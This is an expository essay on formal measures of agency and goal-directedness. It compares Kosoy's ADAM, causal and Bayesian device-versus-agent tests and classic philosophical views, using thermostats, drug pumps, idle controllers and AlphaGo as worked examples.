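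This test works only if the tester can run experiments, or at least knows how they would turn out. Neither a policy nor a trajectory contains this information, because both describe what the system does given its inputs, not how its policy would change if the world worked differently. The system also needs a chance to learn about the change. A plumber who hasn't heard about the wider pipe won't adapt either, so a failure to adapt is good evidence only if the system could have learned about the change. The proof in *Discovering Agents* that the procedure finds the right agents relies on strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every intervention. A commenter on a summary of the paper objected that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and can only observe its effects.

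The test can also give different answers for identical rocks. Suppose a plumber cut the rock to fit the pipe. The rock still wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, but the plumber would have cut a bigger one. Kenton and colleagues say that the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created a system. By that standard, the rock and the plumber together pass the test, while a rock that rolled into the pipe by chance fails. ADAM gives the same result for both rocks because they have the same policy.

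### What would a predictor rather know?

Relative abstracted agency is a ratio that depends on the observer, who is modeled as a predictor with limited computing power and partial information about the world. It divides the value to the predictor of one yes-or-no answer about a system's utility function by the value of one about the system's physical state. The utility function is the one that scores best on a measure like Kosoy's. The ratio should be below 1 for a rock and above 1 for an artificial superintelligence judged by a human.

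Suppose you can win £8 by guessing which of eight equally likely spots a rolling rock will stop at. Your chance is 1/8, so the bet is worth £1. Finding out which side of a boulder the rock will pass might rule out four of the spots and make the bet worth £2, so that physical answer is worth £1. Finding out whether the rock "wants" the valley or "wants" to convince everyone that it is a rock doesn't improve your chance, so that answer is worth nothing, and the ratio of its value to the physical answer's is zero. This agrees with ADAM and uses the fact that a rock's best-fitting goal is arbitrary, since an answer about an arbitrary goal doesn't help predict anything.

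If you are already certain that the rock on the floor will stay put, neither answer improves your prediction, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. The definition avoids this by assuming that both answers have some positive value, but the result then depends on what else the predictor might want to know about the rock.

The definition also seems to need a restriction to simple physical questions, such as where a part is or whether a switch is on. Without this restriction, the predictor could ask, "Is this machine in one of the states that would make it play to win?" That gives the same information as a question about the goal, so the ratio could never be above 1, even for a superintelligence.

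Calculating the ratio requires knowing what the predictor already knows, what it can compute and what it wants the prediction for. The other criteria don't require all three. Dennett thought it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Relative abstracted agency allows this kind of difference, because a physicist who could calculate everything a person was about to do would gain nothing from considering what the person wanted.

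## Is a thermostat an agent?

A rock can do only one thing, so a goal can't explain why it did that instead of something else. A thermostat switches between two actions in a way that keeps a room warm, but people have long disagreed about whether that is enough to make it an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) cites some authors who count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, and others who hold that a thermostat only behaves in some ways as if it were one.

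### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that a thermostat could have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

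McCarthy had standards for ascribing beliefs to a system. The beliefs should be consistent and arise from observation or earlier beliefs, and the system should do what it believes will achieve its goals. He also preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, so he would ascribe none to a stone that never changes or does anything.

McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He thought ascribing them was useful because the same beliefs fit thermostats with very different mechanisms, such as a metal strip and a chip. This is simpler than describing each mechanism. But the rule "heat when it's too cold" also fits both thermostats, and it mentions neither a belief nor a goal.

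In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that contradicts them is false. He thinks we say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature only because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. He also warns that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain how minds differ from livers.

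McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant to include telephones and light switches among the things that have beliefs. He held that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, you might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which number systems include even though nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a single object.

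Searle acknowledges that he asserts his starting point without arguing for it. That would be fair for a rock, but it is weaker for a thermostat, because people disagree about that very case. His worry that beliefs would spread to everything is more serious, and it applies to goals too, since every policy maximises some utility function. McGregor and colleagues prove that a description in terms of goals and beliefs can uniquely single out a system if and only if the system is deterministic. This includes an ideal thermostat, but also an ideal light switch.

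Dennett agrees with McCarthy, with reservations. He called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, he is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but points out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If the same mechanism were connected to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed instead. We can say only that it believes something is too much one way or the other and wants to correct it.

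Bennett objects that Dennett should not have counted the thermostat as an agent, because its behaviour has no variety for a goal to unify. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is no need to say that the creature wants food, and the same goes for a plain thermostat. Bennett grants that this is a matter of degree, but he thinks that some things have too little variety to count.

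### When the rule is as short as the goal

Orseau and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why the thermostat is so hard to classify. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the set point, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the set point. The two descriptions are about equally simple, which puts the thermostat on what they call the "knife edge". (In their gridworld, a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall falls clearly on the device side.)

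In the toy room, the thermostat is the policy "heat when cold", which takes 3 bits. It makes every hour comfortable and no shorter policy does, so its credit under the goal "comfortable temperature" is 3 bits. The goal also takes 3 bits to state, so the score is 3 − 3 = 0. Having no goal also scores 0, so ADAM rates "the thermostat wants a comfortable room" and "the thermostat wants nothing" equally.

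We now change the goal's length by one bit and keep everything else fixed. The table also gives the scores under the variant g′ and the probability of "agent" from the device-versus-agent method, again after ten hours of watching and with no allowance for mistakes.

| Length of "comfortable temperature" | Score under g | Score under g′ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | +1 | about +0.6 | about 2/3 |
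| 3 bits | 0 | about −0.4 | about 1/2 |
| 4 bits | −1 | about −1.4 | about 1/3 |
| Constant function, for comparison | 0 | −2 | |

Under g, having no goal loses to a 2-bit goal but beats a 4-bit goal. Under g′, the comfort goal wins in all three rows, and it would need 5 bits to lose. The odds from the device-versus-agent method shift from two to one in favour of an agent to two to one against. As with heat-when-hot, watching for longer wouldn't help.

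The rows differ only in the language used to describe the thermostat. A heating engineer's language might have a short word for "comfortable", while a language for describing circuits might have a short word for "heat when cold". The criterion places the thermostat at the boundary, so the choice of language determines whether it counts as an agent.

The heat-when-hot controller shows that the choice is arbitrary. We would also write the thermostat's contrived utility function as "comfortable temperature." That goal is one bit shorter than heat-when-hot's discomfort goal only because we gave the language a word for comfort. If we gave it a word for discomfort instead, the two controllers would swap scores.

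A light switch raises Searle's worry again. If we relabel "cold" as "switch up", "hot" as "switch down" and "heat" as "light on", the thermostat's policy becomes the light switch's policy, its goal becomes "the light should match the switch", and the scores don't change. McCarthy wanted to include the thermostat and leave out the light switch, but the toy calculation can't distinguish them. A real thermostat differs from a light switch because its output affects its later inputs. When it turns on the heat, the room warms and its later readings change. The toy room leaves out this feedback, since its readings are random whatever the heater does.

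### How much could a bigger controller score?

A thermostat is a small finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. The machine's transition table gives the output and the next state for each state and each possible reading. With *n* states, naming the next state takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the table's length is of order *n* log *n*, and g is at most of that order.

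McCarthy's thermostat has two states, heating and not heating. It needs both because when the room is OK, it keeps doing what it was already doing. With two states and three possible readings, its table has six entries. Each entry needs only one bit because the output always matches the next state, so the thermostat's score is at most about 6 bits, plus a constant for the program that reads the table. A change of language could easily shift the score by more than that.

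A controller with a weekly timer has far more states. If it tracks the hour of the week and whether the heat is on, it has 168 × 2 = 336 states. With three readings, the full table has 1,008 entries of 9 bits each, or about 9,000 bits. Most of the table only records the clock advancing, so it can be shortened. If the family's hours are irregular, a shorter description would list 168 yes-or-no settings and add, say, 12 bits for the clock and the heating rule, for a total of 180 bits.

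Whether a 180-bit policy earns a high score depends on where the timetable goes. The goal "comfortable during these hours, with the heater off otherwise" contains the timetable too, so it also takes about 180 bits and the score is back near zero. The goal "warm when the family is at home" might take only 15 bits. The simplified version of ADAM, which treats the environment as given, would then score the controller at 180 − 15 = 165. The full version also subtracts 168 bits for a prior that contains the family's timetable, which gives 165 − 168 = −3. So a longer memory doesn't by itself move a controller away from the boundary.

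A scheduler that remembers one bit about each of a building's twenty rooms has 2^20 states, or about a million, so the bound of *n* log₂ *n* is about 21 million bits for each possible input. Twenty separate thermostats, each remembering whether its own heat is on, have just as many states between them. But a program that runs a thermostat in every room is hardly longer than a program for one thermostat, so the twenty would score about as badly as one. A large bound allows a high score but doesn't guarantee one. The scheduler could score higher if the boiler could heat only five rooms at once, fuel prices changed by the hour and heat leaked between rooms. "Keep everyone comfortable as cheaply as possible" would still be a short goal, but matching the scheduler's results might take a long program.

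It still seems to be an open question whether any machines come close to the bound. Kosoy's more modest question, whether the best scores for *n*-state machines even grow in proportion to *n*, also seems to be open. A commenter suggested a way to show that the true limit is much lower. A program could try every machine with up to *n* states and then imitate whichever does best at the goal, so it would do at least as well as any *n*-state controller. Writing it takes only the goal, the prior, the number *n* and fixed search instructions. After subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal and the prior, a million-state controller could score no more than about 20 bits plus the length of those instructions, instead of many millions.

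Kosoy replied that no program can carry out this search, because it requires computing expected utilities under the Solomonoff prior. The commenter accepted this. Building extra information into the program would allow it to approximate the calculation, but would also make it longer.

The obstacle disappears if the environment is simple and fixed and the run is finite, as in a week in the toy room. A program can then calculate how well each machine does and pick the best, so the commenter's lower limit applies. This matters for real heating controllers because an engineer would normally judge them on a simple model of a building, not on every computable world.

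### Broken heaters and open windows

Another way to find out whether a thermostat pursues a temperature is to change its surroundings. In an ordinary room, the rule "heat when the reading is cold" and the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" lead to the same behavior. If we can find surroundings where they would lead to different behavior, we can see which one the thermostat follows.

An open window is an easy test, and the thermostat does well. Suppose a room needs 20 minutes of heat an hour with the window closed and 40 with it open. A timer that always heats for 20 minutes an hour will let the room go cold when someone opens the window. A thermostat will keep the heat on for longer, and if the heater is powerful enough, the room will stay near 20 degrees. This is a good reason to think a thermostat is closer to having a goal than a timer is. But the test doesn't distinguish the thermostat's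 goal from its rule, because both require it to keep heating. If the thermostat could also close the window, or if its goal included saving fuel, then heating all night with the window open would count against it.

A broken heater is a harder case. The thermostat keeps calling for heat as long as the reading is cold, whether or not the heater responds. Someone who wanted a warm room would eventually notice that the heater wasn't working and plug in another or call a repairer. The thermostat can't do either, so we can't attribute its failure entirely to the lack of a goal about temperature. The test is fairer if we connect a spare heater to a second output and add a reading that shows whether the first heater is working. A plain thermostat would still fail, because its rule never turns on the spare.

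McCarthy describes a fault of this kind in his own house. It was too hot upstairs because the hot-water valve was stuck and didn't close when a controller tried to turn the water off. He had wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, but no thermostat was mistaken. The system couldn't detect the valve's failure, so it couldn't take it into account. The household shut everything down until the whole house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy notes that the system was physically capable of doing the same.

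A candle under a thermostat makes it turn off the furnace in a cold room, but a person whose only information came from the thermostat's thermometer would do the same. Bennett's account allows for such mistakes, provided the behaviour would have worked in situations the animal perceives as similar. The candle would be evidence against a goal only if the system had another way to discover the trick, such as a second thermometer across the room, and ignored it.

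We can add a test like this to the toy room. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has crossed the wires, so that "on" turns the heater off and "off" turns it on. At the end of each hour, a second reading shows whether the hour was comfortable. The goal, still 3 bits, is to get as many comfortable readings as possible. Over 100 hours, a plain thermostat gets 100 comfortable readings if the wires are right and none if they are crossed, for an average of 90. An adaptive controller starts the same way but swaps its outputs after an uncomfortable hour. If the wires are crossed, it loses only the first hour, so it averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 99 = 99.9.

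If the adaptive policy takes 8 bits and no shorter policy does as well, it scores 8 − 3 = 5. The plain thermostat still scores 3 − 3 = 0. ADAM scores the two differently because a policy includes what a system would do after every history, including those where the heating fails. Defining the goal by a reading the controller receives, rather than by what the controller does, also helps because the goal no longer just restates the rule.

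An observer who has only a trajectory can't tell whether a thermostat is following a rule or pursuing a goal while its wires are connected correctly. If the wires are crossed, watching a plain thermostat for ten hours would help tell the two apart. It follows its rule all ten times, but after the first hour every choice is wrong for the goal. If we apply the allowance for mistakes in the method of Orseau and colleagues to both descriptions, this behaviour has a probability of 1/11 under the rule and 1/110 under the goal. The rule and the goal started equal at 3 bits each, so the rule is now ten times as probable.

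Dennett imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people shivering and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Dennett argues that each addition makes it harder to use the same machine to regulate a water tank or a train, until it makes sense to say that its beliefs are about heat and about this room. The additions should also raise the thermostat's score, because a rule that covers shivering, fuel dealers and draughts gets longer with every new situation, while the goal "keep the people in this room warm" stays short.

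## What goal does an agent have if it does nothing?

An observer can learn something from when a thermostat switches between its two actions, but much less from an idle system. Suppose three hospital patients each have a drug pump. Once a minute, each pump reads its patient's heart rhythm and then either holds off or gives one of 64 doses. All three patients have a normal rhythm all night, and no pump gives a dose.

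The three pumps have identical trajectories but different policies. The blank pump would give no dose whatever the readings were. The standby pump is waiting for a dangerous rhythm and has a suitable dose ready for each kind. The cautious pump estimates what each dose would do to its patient, and all night it has calculated that any dose would do more harm than good.

ADAM works from policies, so it can separate the blank pump from the other two. "Always hold off" takes perhaps 2 bits, so the blank pump can score almost nothing. Suppose the shortest program that treats patients as well as the standby pump takes 5,000 bits, and the goal of a normal rhythm takes 1,000 bits together with the prior. The standby pump then scores at least 4,000. This holds however rare emergencies are, as long as the prior gives them some probability. A program that copied the standby pump except in a one-in-a-million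 emergency would have slightly lower expected utility, so it wouldn't count as treating patients equally well.

### What a quiet night can show

Orseau and colleagues' method works from trajectories, so it gives all three pumps the same result. The rule "always hold off" takes 2 bits and the goal "no doses" takes, say, 3. As with heat-when-hot, the goal is one bit longer than the rule and makes the same predictions, so the probability that each pump is an agent is about 1/3, however many quiet nights the observer watches.

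The standby pump's first dose rules out "always hold off". Suppose each kind of emergency needs a different dose. A device description that lists the doses needs about 6 more bits for each one, ignoring the bits needed to describe the emergency. The goal "keep the rhythm normal" takes 20 bits however many kinds there are, because the method assumes that an agent knows its environment, including what the drugs do. After three kinds of emergency, both descriptions take 20 bits. After ten, the list takes 62 bits, 42 more than the goal, so the odds are about four trillion to one in favour of an agent.

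*Measuring Goal-Directedness* lets an observer estimate a policy's score by averaging over trajectories, and the estimate approaches the true score as trajectories accumulate. But the score weights each decision by how often it comes up. If emergencies are very rare, the blank pump and the standby pump score nearly the same, even when the observer knows both policies completely.

An engineer can find out what a pump would do in other circumstances by reading its code, but with a person we can only watch what they actually do. Kosoy discusses this gap between trajectories and policies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and proposes starting from a hypothesis about which programs the universe is running. If a person is one of those programs, the program determines what they would do in every situation, including those that never occur.

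Even a complete policy may not show why an agent is idle. Suppose someone has wrongly told the cautious pump that its drug is a deadly poison, and no reading could change its estimate. It will give no doses after any history, so its policy is the same as the blank pump's and ADAM gives both the same score, however much the cautious pump calculates. The causal test from *Discovering Agents* could tell the two apart. An engineer could replace the drug with a safe one, correct the pump's information about it and see whether the pump starts giving doses. But if the pump could learn of the change through its ordinary inputs, its policy would already cover that case, and ADAM could detect the difference too.

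### Leaving the heater off

The idle policy in the toy room, "always off", is 2 bits long. Under g, the goal "heater off" gets 2 bits of credit, because no shorter policy keeps the heater off as much, but it takes 3 bits to state. Its score is therefore 2 − 3 = −1, which is lower than the score of 0 for having no goal.

Under g′, always-off has a weight of 1/3 in the baseline and is the only policy that never heats. "Heater off" therefore scores log₂ 3 − 3, or about −1.4, which is higher than the score of −2 for having no goal. As with heat-when-hot, the result reverses because g credits even the shortest policy for its length.

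We can also replace the baseline distribution with coin-flipping. Suppose the controller runs for 100 hours, and the readings alternate between cold and hot. A policy that tosses a fair coin every hour has a 2^−100 chance of leaving the heater off throughout. The credit is now 100 bits, so "heater off" scores 97.

| Goal ascribed to always-off | Score under g | Score under g′ | Score with a coin-flip baseline |
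|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant function) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Heater off | −1 | about −1.4 | 97 |
| Comfortable temperature | −1 | about −2.7 | about −2.1 |

With the coin-flip baseline, an idle controller looks strongly agentic, and after 1,000 hours it would score 997. This baseline makes a new choice every hour, so idling for 100 hours requires 100 tosses in a row to come up "idle". With the simplicity-weighted baseline, one short instruction covers every hour, so the chance of idling stays at 1/3 however long the run.

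Any sequence of 100 outputs is equally unlikely under coin-flipping, so a patternless sequence would also get 100 bits of credit. But a goal that picks out a patternless sequence takes about 100 bits to state, which cancels the credit. Idling scores high because its goal is short. A short program can also produce idling, but the coin-flip baseline ignores this because program length is used to measure the penalty for the goal and not the credit.

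The result is even stranger when the readings are random. The policy then needs an entry for every possible run of readings, 2^101 − 2 in all. If we fill in the entries by tossing coins, the policy matches the idle controller only if every toss comes up "off". The controller therefore gets credit for about 2.5 × 10^30 bits, even though it might be idle just because its battery is flat.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also compares a system with uniformly random choice, though it doesn't charge for the length of the goal. Always-off gets the full 100 bits for "heater off" over 100 hours, or 1 bit an hour. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time gets only about 0.28 bits per decision. The measure also gives always-off 100 bits for the goal "heater on", because it treats being reliably worst at a goal the same as being reliably best. (MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version,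 in which this would be −100.)

They interpret their score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and say that larger problems provide more of it. On that interpretation, the idle heater's score of 100 bits is correct, because the heater is not behaving randomly. But the score isn't evidence that the heater has a goal rather than a flat battery. A random policy is a more sensible comparison for someone lying still in a scanner, who has to resist an urge to move every few seconds.

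A different baseline gives an idle agent a score of exactly zero. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends Legg and Hutter's measure to worlds that punish as well as reward. It pairs each world with a mirror image in which every reward becomes an equal punishment. If an agent that blindly repeats one action happens to collect a reward of 0.4 in some world, it collects −0.4 in the mirror world. These cancel if both worlds have the same weight, which requires a programming language in which the shortest programs for the two worlds are equally long. Alexander and Hutter construct such a language by starting every program with a keyword that sets whether the rewards are reversed.

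Idle agents aren't the only ones that get this zero, though. Every agent that ignores its rewards does, including one that plays brilliant chess for other reasons. The standby pump would also score zero if its doses depended only on the patient's heart.

### An agent frozen by fear

Kosoy gives an example of an agent that could want almost anything and still do nothing useful. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of programming language, and for some choices AIXI repeats the same action forever because any other action might lead to an inescapable "hell". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct such a prior for any computable policy, including "do nothing". For that policy, the construction adds a world that behaves as an ordinary prior would predict while the agent does nothing, but gives no more reward once the agent does anything else.

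Suppose this hell world has ten times the weight of the ordinary prior, and values range from 0 to 1. Acting is worth 0 in the hell world and at most 1 otherwise, so its weighted average is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the agent expects 0.3 from staying idle, it should therefore stay idle. It also can't discover its mistake by waiting, because the hell world and the ordinary prior make the same predictions about what happens to an idle agent, and so their relative weights don't change while it stays idle.

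Leike and Hutter use this to show that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is subjective. With a suitable choice of language, the policy "do nothing" scores as close to the maximum as we like.

ADAM subtracts bits for this prior, as it does for the twitching robot's. Leike and Hutter estimate that describing the rigged machine takes the length of the policy it enforces, plus some bits for the strength of the threat and some fixed instructions, so this subtraction cancels the policy's credit. If the rigged machine takes 57 bits to describe in the toy room, "Wants a comfortable room but dreads turning on the heater" scores 2 − 3 − 57 = −58 for always-off.

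For an idle policy, the penalty on the prior isn't strictly needed under g, because without it the frightened reading would score 2 − 3 = −1 and lose to ascribing no goal. Under g′, the frightened reading would score about −1.4 without the penalty, which ties with "wants the heater off" and beats ascribing no goal, so the penalty does change the result. With the coin-flip baseline, the penalty isn't enough to make the frightened reading lose, since it still scores 100 − 3 − 57 = 40.

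Leike and Hutter's agent won't necessarily stay idle. The threat works only while the agent expects idling to be worth more than some threshold, which is 0.1 with the weights above. Below that, the threatened loss is small, and the agent may start to act. Such an agent resembles the standby pump, with a low expected value from idling as the trigger, and its complete policy could be complicated enough to get a high score from ADAM.

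An agent might also do nothing because it expects its actions to make no difference. Leike and Hutter construct a prior for this case too, where the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps. This prior has a shorter description because it contains the number of steps instead of a policy. But all policies tie under it, as they do under a constant utility function, so idling scores no better than anything else the agent could do.

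### One idle policy, two goals

Kosoy hoped that an ideal agent's policy would fit only one goal, or nearly so. She conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, those functions must be locally equivalent. That is, near any infinite history, one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

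A commenter, frank r, asked whether one could change the utility of something far from what the policy does without changing which policy is best. If a strange Go position were worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. For example, setting the utility to zero after an action the best policy never takes leaves that policy best. One repair she suggested was to let utility depend only on the agent's observations, not its actions.

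Another counterexample in the discussion defeats this repair, and it uses an agent that always takes the same action. Suppose the agent can do nothing or press a button, and after each choice it sees a green or red light. Let *k* be the number of green lights before the first red one. The two utility functions are

U₁ = 1 − 2^−*k* and U₂ = 1 − 3^−*k*,

and both equal 1 if the light is green forever. They aren't locally equivalent near the all-green history. To turn U₂'s shortfall from 1 into U₁'s, we would have to multiply by 1.5 when *k* is 1, by 2.25 when *k* is 2 and by ever larger numbers after that, so no single number works.

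Suppose the prior gives a 3/4 chance to a world where doing nothing always produces green and pressing the button always produces red. After *n* green lights, doing nothing leaves an expected shortfall of at most 0.625 × 2^−*n* under U₁, while pressing the button leaves at least 0.75 × 2^−*n*. Under U₂, these bounds are 0.5 × 3^−*n* and 0.75 × 3^−*n*. Doing nothing is therefore the best policy for both goals.

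The two goals would lead to different choices if the agent had other options. Suppose it could have either exactly one green light or a gamble with a 60% chance of green forever and a 40% chance of immediate red. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both functions. One green light is worth 0.5 under U₁ and about 0.67 under U₂, so the agent should gamble if its goal is U₁ and refuse if its goal is U₂. Someone who wanted to help this agent couldn't tell from its policy in the original world which option to choose.

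This refutes the repaired conjecture but not Kosoy's broader hope. She expects stable goals only when the score is high, and "always do nothing" is such a short policy that its score is near zero. The commenter who proposed the example acknowledged this but suspected that policies with infinite scores have the same problem. They said a concrete example would be hard to find because the policy would have to be uncomputable.

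### Goals about the state of the world

Kosoy also suggested a repair that uses instrumental reward functions, which depend only on the state of the world. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines that state by how the world would respond to anything the agent might do from now on. If no experiment could tell two situations apart, they count as the same state and must have the same reward. The essay proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

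Its example is a machine that wants paperclips inside a closed box. The machine can pull levers to shape scrap metal and open a shutter to check the result, although opening the shutter ruins the paperclips. The paperclips can be part of its goal because it has a way to find out about them, even though it can't see them most of the time.

The essay contrasts instrumental reward functions with semi-instrumental ones, which can also depend on the agent's past actions and observations. For any policy and any prior, some semi-instrumental function makes that policy optimal. The twitching robot's contrived goal is semi-instrumental, and so is "a point for every step in which I do nothing". Requiring rewards to be instrumental excludes both goals without measuring their description length.

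In the toy room, this requirement excludes too much. The heater never affects the readings there, so the controller can't later detect any effect of its actions. By the essay's definition, the room is always in the same state, and the only reward function left is a constant one. This rules out "heater off" as a goal, but it also rules out "comfortable temperature", which was the thermostat's goal.

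A real room stays warm after the heater has been on, and the heater uses up fuel. The restriction therefore allows the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees", but it also allows "keep the fuel tank full". An always-off controller achieves the second goal perfectly, since the tank is already full and only heating would empty it. So the restriction removes the goal of being idle but leaves many goals that idleness serves. It also doesn't change the idle controller's score much, because "always off" is still only 2 bits long.

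The restriction can also exclude goals that people would take seriously. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a bodyguard robot that blocks a bullet with its body. If we represent the robot's destruction by a special observation that it receives forever afterwards, every outcome after its destruction counts as the same state. An instrumental reward function then has to give the same value whether the person lives or dies, so it can't explain why the robot blocked the bullet.

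We can test whether an idle agent already has what it wants by taking that thing away and seeing whether the agent tries to get it back. For example, if a cat and a cushion are lying still on a sofa and we move both to the floor, the cushion will stay there, but the cat may climb back up.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* gives a precise version of this argument. It assumes that the agent can move from any state to any other at each step, that it knows where each move leads and that only the final state matters. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay wherever it starts. For staying to be optimal on both the floor and the sofa, the two must be equally good. The same holds for every pair of states, so this policy is optimal only if all states are equally good, which amounts to having no goal. If the cat instead returns to the sofa from everywhere else, its policy is also optimal for a goal that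 values the sofa most.

The argument holds only if the agent can move freely. If someone has shut the living room door, the cat may stay on the hall floor even though it would rather be on the sofa.

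## Do criteria that exclude thermostats also exclude capable agents?

Rocks, thermostats and idle heaters all score near zero on ADAM because very short programs can match them. That seems right for a rock, but a short program can also be a very capable agent. For example, a short program could try every plan and carry out the best one, and given enough time it would play perfect chess. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time, so a criterion that relies on it may give this program a score close to a thermostat's.

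*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat pursues a temperature, while a chess engine pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead. A useful agency score should at least put the chess engine higher, by a wider margin than a change of programming language could produce.

### A short program for a strong agent

A commenter on Kosoy's 2023 proposal turned this worry into an argument. No program can be AIXI, but some programs approximate it, with a precision that depends on a number *n*. Such a program consists of general planning instructions, a goal and *n*, so its length is about

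*c* + K(U) + K(*n*),

where *c* is the length of the instructions.

A huge *n* can have a short description. The Ackermann function A grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, yet its definition fits in a few lines of code. If we count that definition as part of *c*, setting *n* to A(*k*, *k*) takes only about log₂ *k* bits.

Suppose *c* is 1,000 bits, the goal takes 3,000 bits and *k* is 4. The agent's program then takes 4,002 bits. Since g's credit can't exceed the length of that program, the agent scores at most 4,002 − 3,000 = 1,002 bits under its own goal. Raising *k* to a million would make the agent far more thorough but raise that maximum by only 18 bits.

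The commenter also considered other goals, since one might give a better score. A goal of 2,000 bits or more can't score above 4,002 − 2,000 = 2,002. For a shorter goal, a rival program can pursue that goal directly with the same instructions and precision. If the goal takes 500 bits, the rival takes 1,502, and the score is at most 1,502 − 500 = 1,002. So the agent never scores more than 2*c* + log₂ *k*.

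The step about shorter goals assumes that the rival does at least as well at its own goal as an agent pursuing something else. This assumption may be false for some goals, because an approximation can make lucky mistakes. The commenter thought such exceptions would be strange, and that it would be disappointing if ADAM worked only because of them.

The gap between the agent's limit of about 2,000 bits and the 6 bits or so that a thermostat could score is no larger than the shifts that a change of language can cause. The limit depends on *c*, the length of a planning program, and a language with a built-in planning command could reduce *c* to almost nothing.

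Kosoy holds that some computable policies have arbitrarily high scores. Policies could get such scores by containing facts that no short program can work out. One source of these facts is Chaitin's constant, a number whose binary digits encode which programs eventually halt. An agent with the first 10,000 digits built in could calculate the Solomonoff prior more accurately than a much shorter program could, and so might do very slightly better at some goal. That improvement could add about 10,000 bits to its score. ADAM may therefore give an agent a much higher score for knowing which extremely slow programs halt than for planning extremely well.

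Kosoy replied that the objection was important and that she was well aware of it. It is why she expects ADAM without limits on computation to be only a toy model. She wants a realistic version to use a complexity measure that accounts for computation.

### AlphaGo's policy network

The problem also affects real systems, including the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted experts' moves 57% of the time, then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). Without looking ahead, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that runs 100,000 simulations for each move.

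The network is as reactive as a thermostat. It takes in a board position and, a few milliseconds later, puts out a probability for each legal move. Orseau and colleagues use it to argue that an entirely reactive system can still strongly invite the intentional stance. (As a finite-state machine it needs only one internal state, but its table would need an entry for every board position, so the bound on small controllers doesn't force its score to be low.)

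Suppose the network has four million weights of 32 bits each. Listing them takes 128 million bits, while describing the rules of Go, the aim of winning and the opponents might take 3,000. On these figures, the network looks like an ideal candidate for having a goal.

But a program doesn't need to list the weights if it can produce them by training. For this exact network, training might not save any bits, because the program would have to contain the human games, and 30 million moves at up to 8 bits each could take 240 million bits. ADAM's rivals, however, only have to play as well as the network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a later program, AlphaGo Zero, from the rules alone. It began with random play and learned from 29 million games against itself over about 40 days.

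Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network reached a rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. This is only 89 points below the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion. A program containing the rules of Go, the training method and a random seed can therefore produce a player that is presumably much stronger than the 2016 network without search. If this program takes 100,000 bits, the 2016 network can't get more than 100,000 bits of credit under ADAM, however many weights it has.

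An even shorter rival program searches every sequence of moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues put Go at about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives 250^150 sequences, or about 10^360. A program that searched all of them, given a description of how its opponents tend to play, would do at least as well as any other player. It might need only 1,000 bits on top of the 3,000 for the game, the aim and the opponents. The network would then score at most 4,000 − 3,000 = 1,000. Our earlier score of 47,000 for a Go network depended on the assumption that no program shorter than 50,000 bits could match it.

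In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) find the same difficulty with AlphaZero, another game-playing program that learns without human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so by Kolmogorov complexity its large, superhuman network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues think this clearly misses what the network learned. But the length of a full list of the network's weights can greatly overstate what it learned. They instead measure how much structure there was to learn by finding the program that, within a time limit, minimizes the combined length of the program and the compressed data, and then counting only the program's length.

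### Charging for computation

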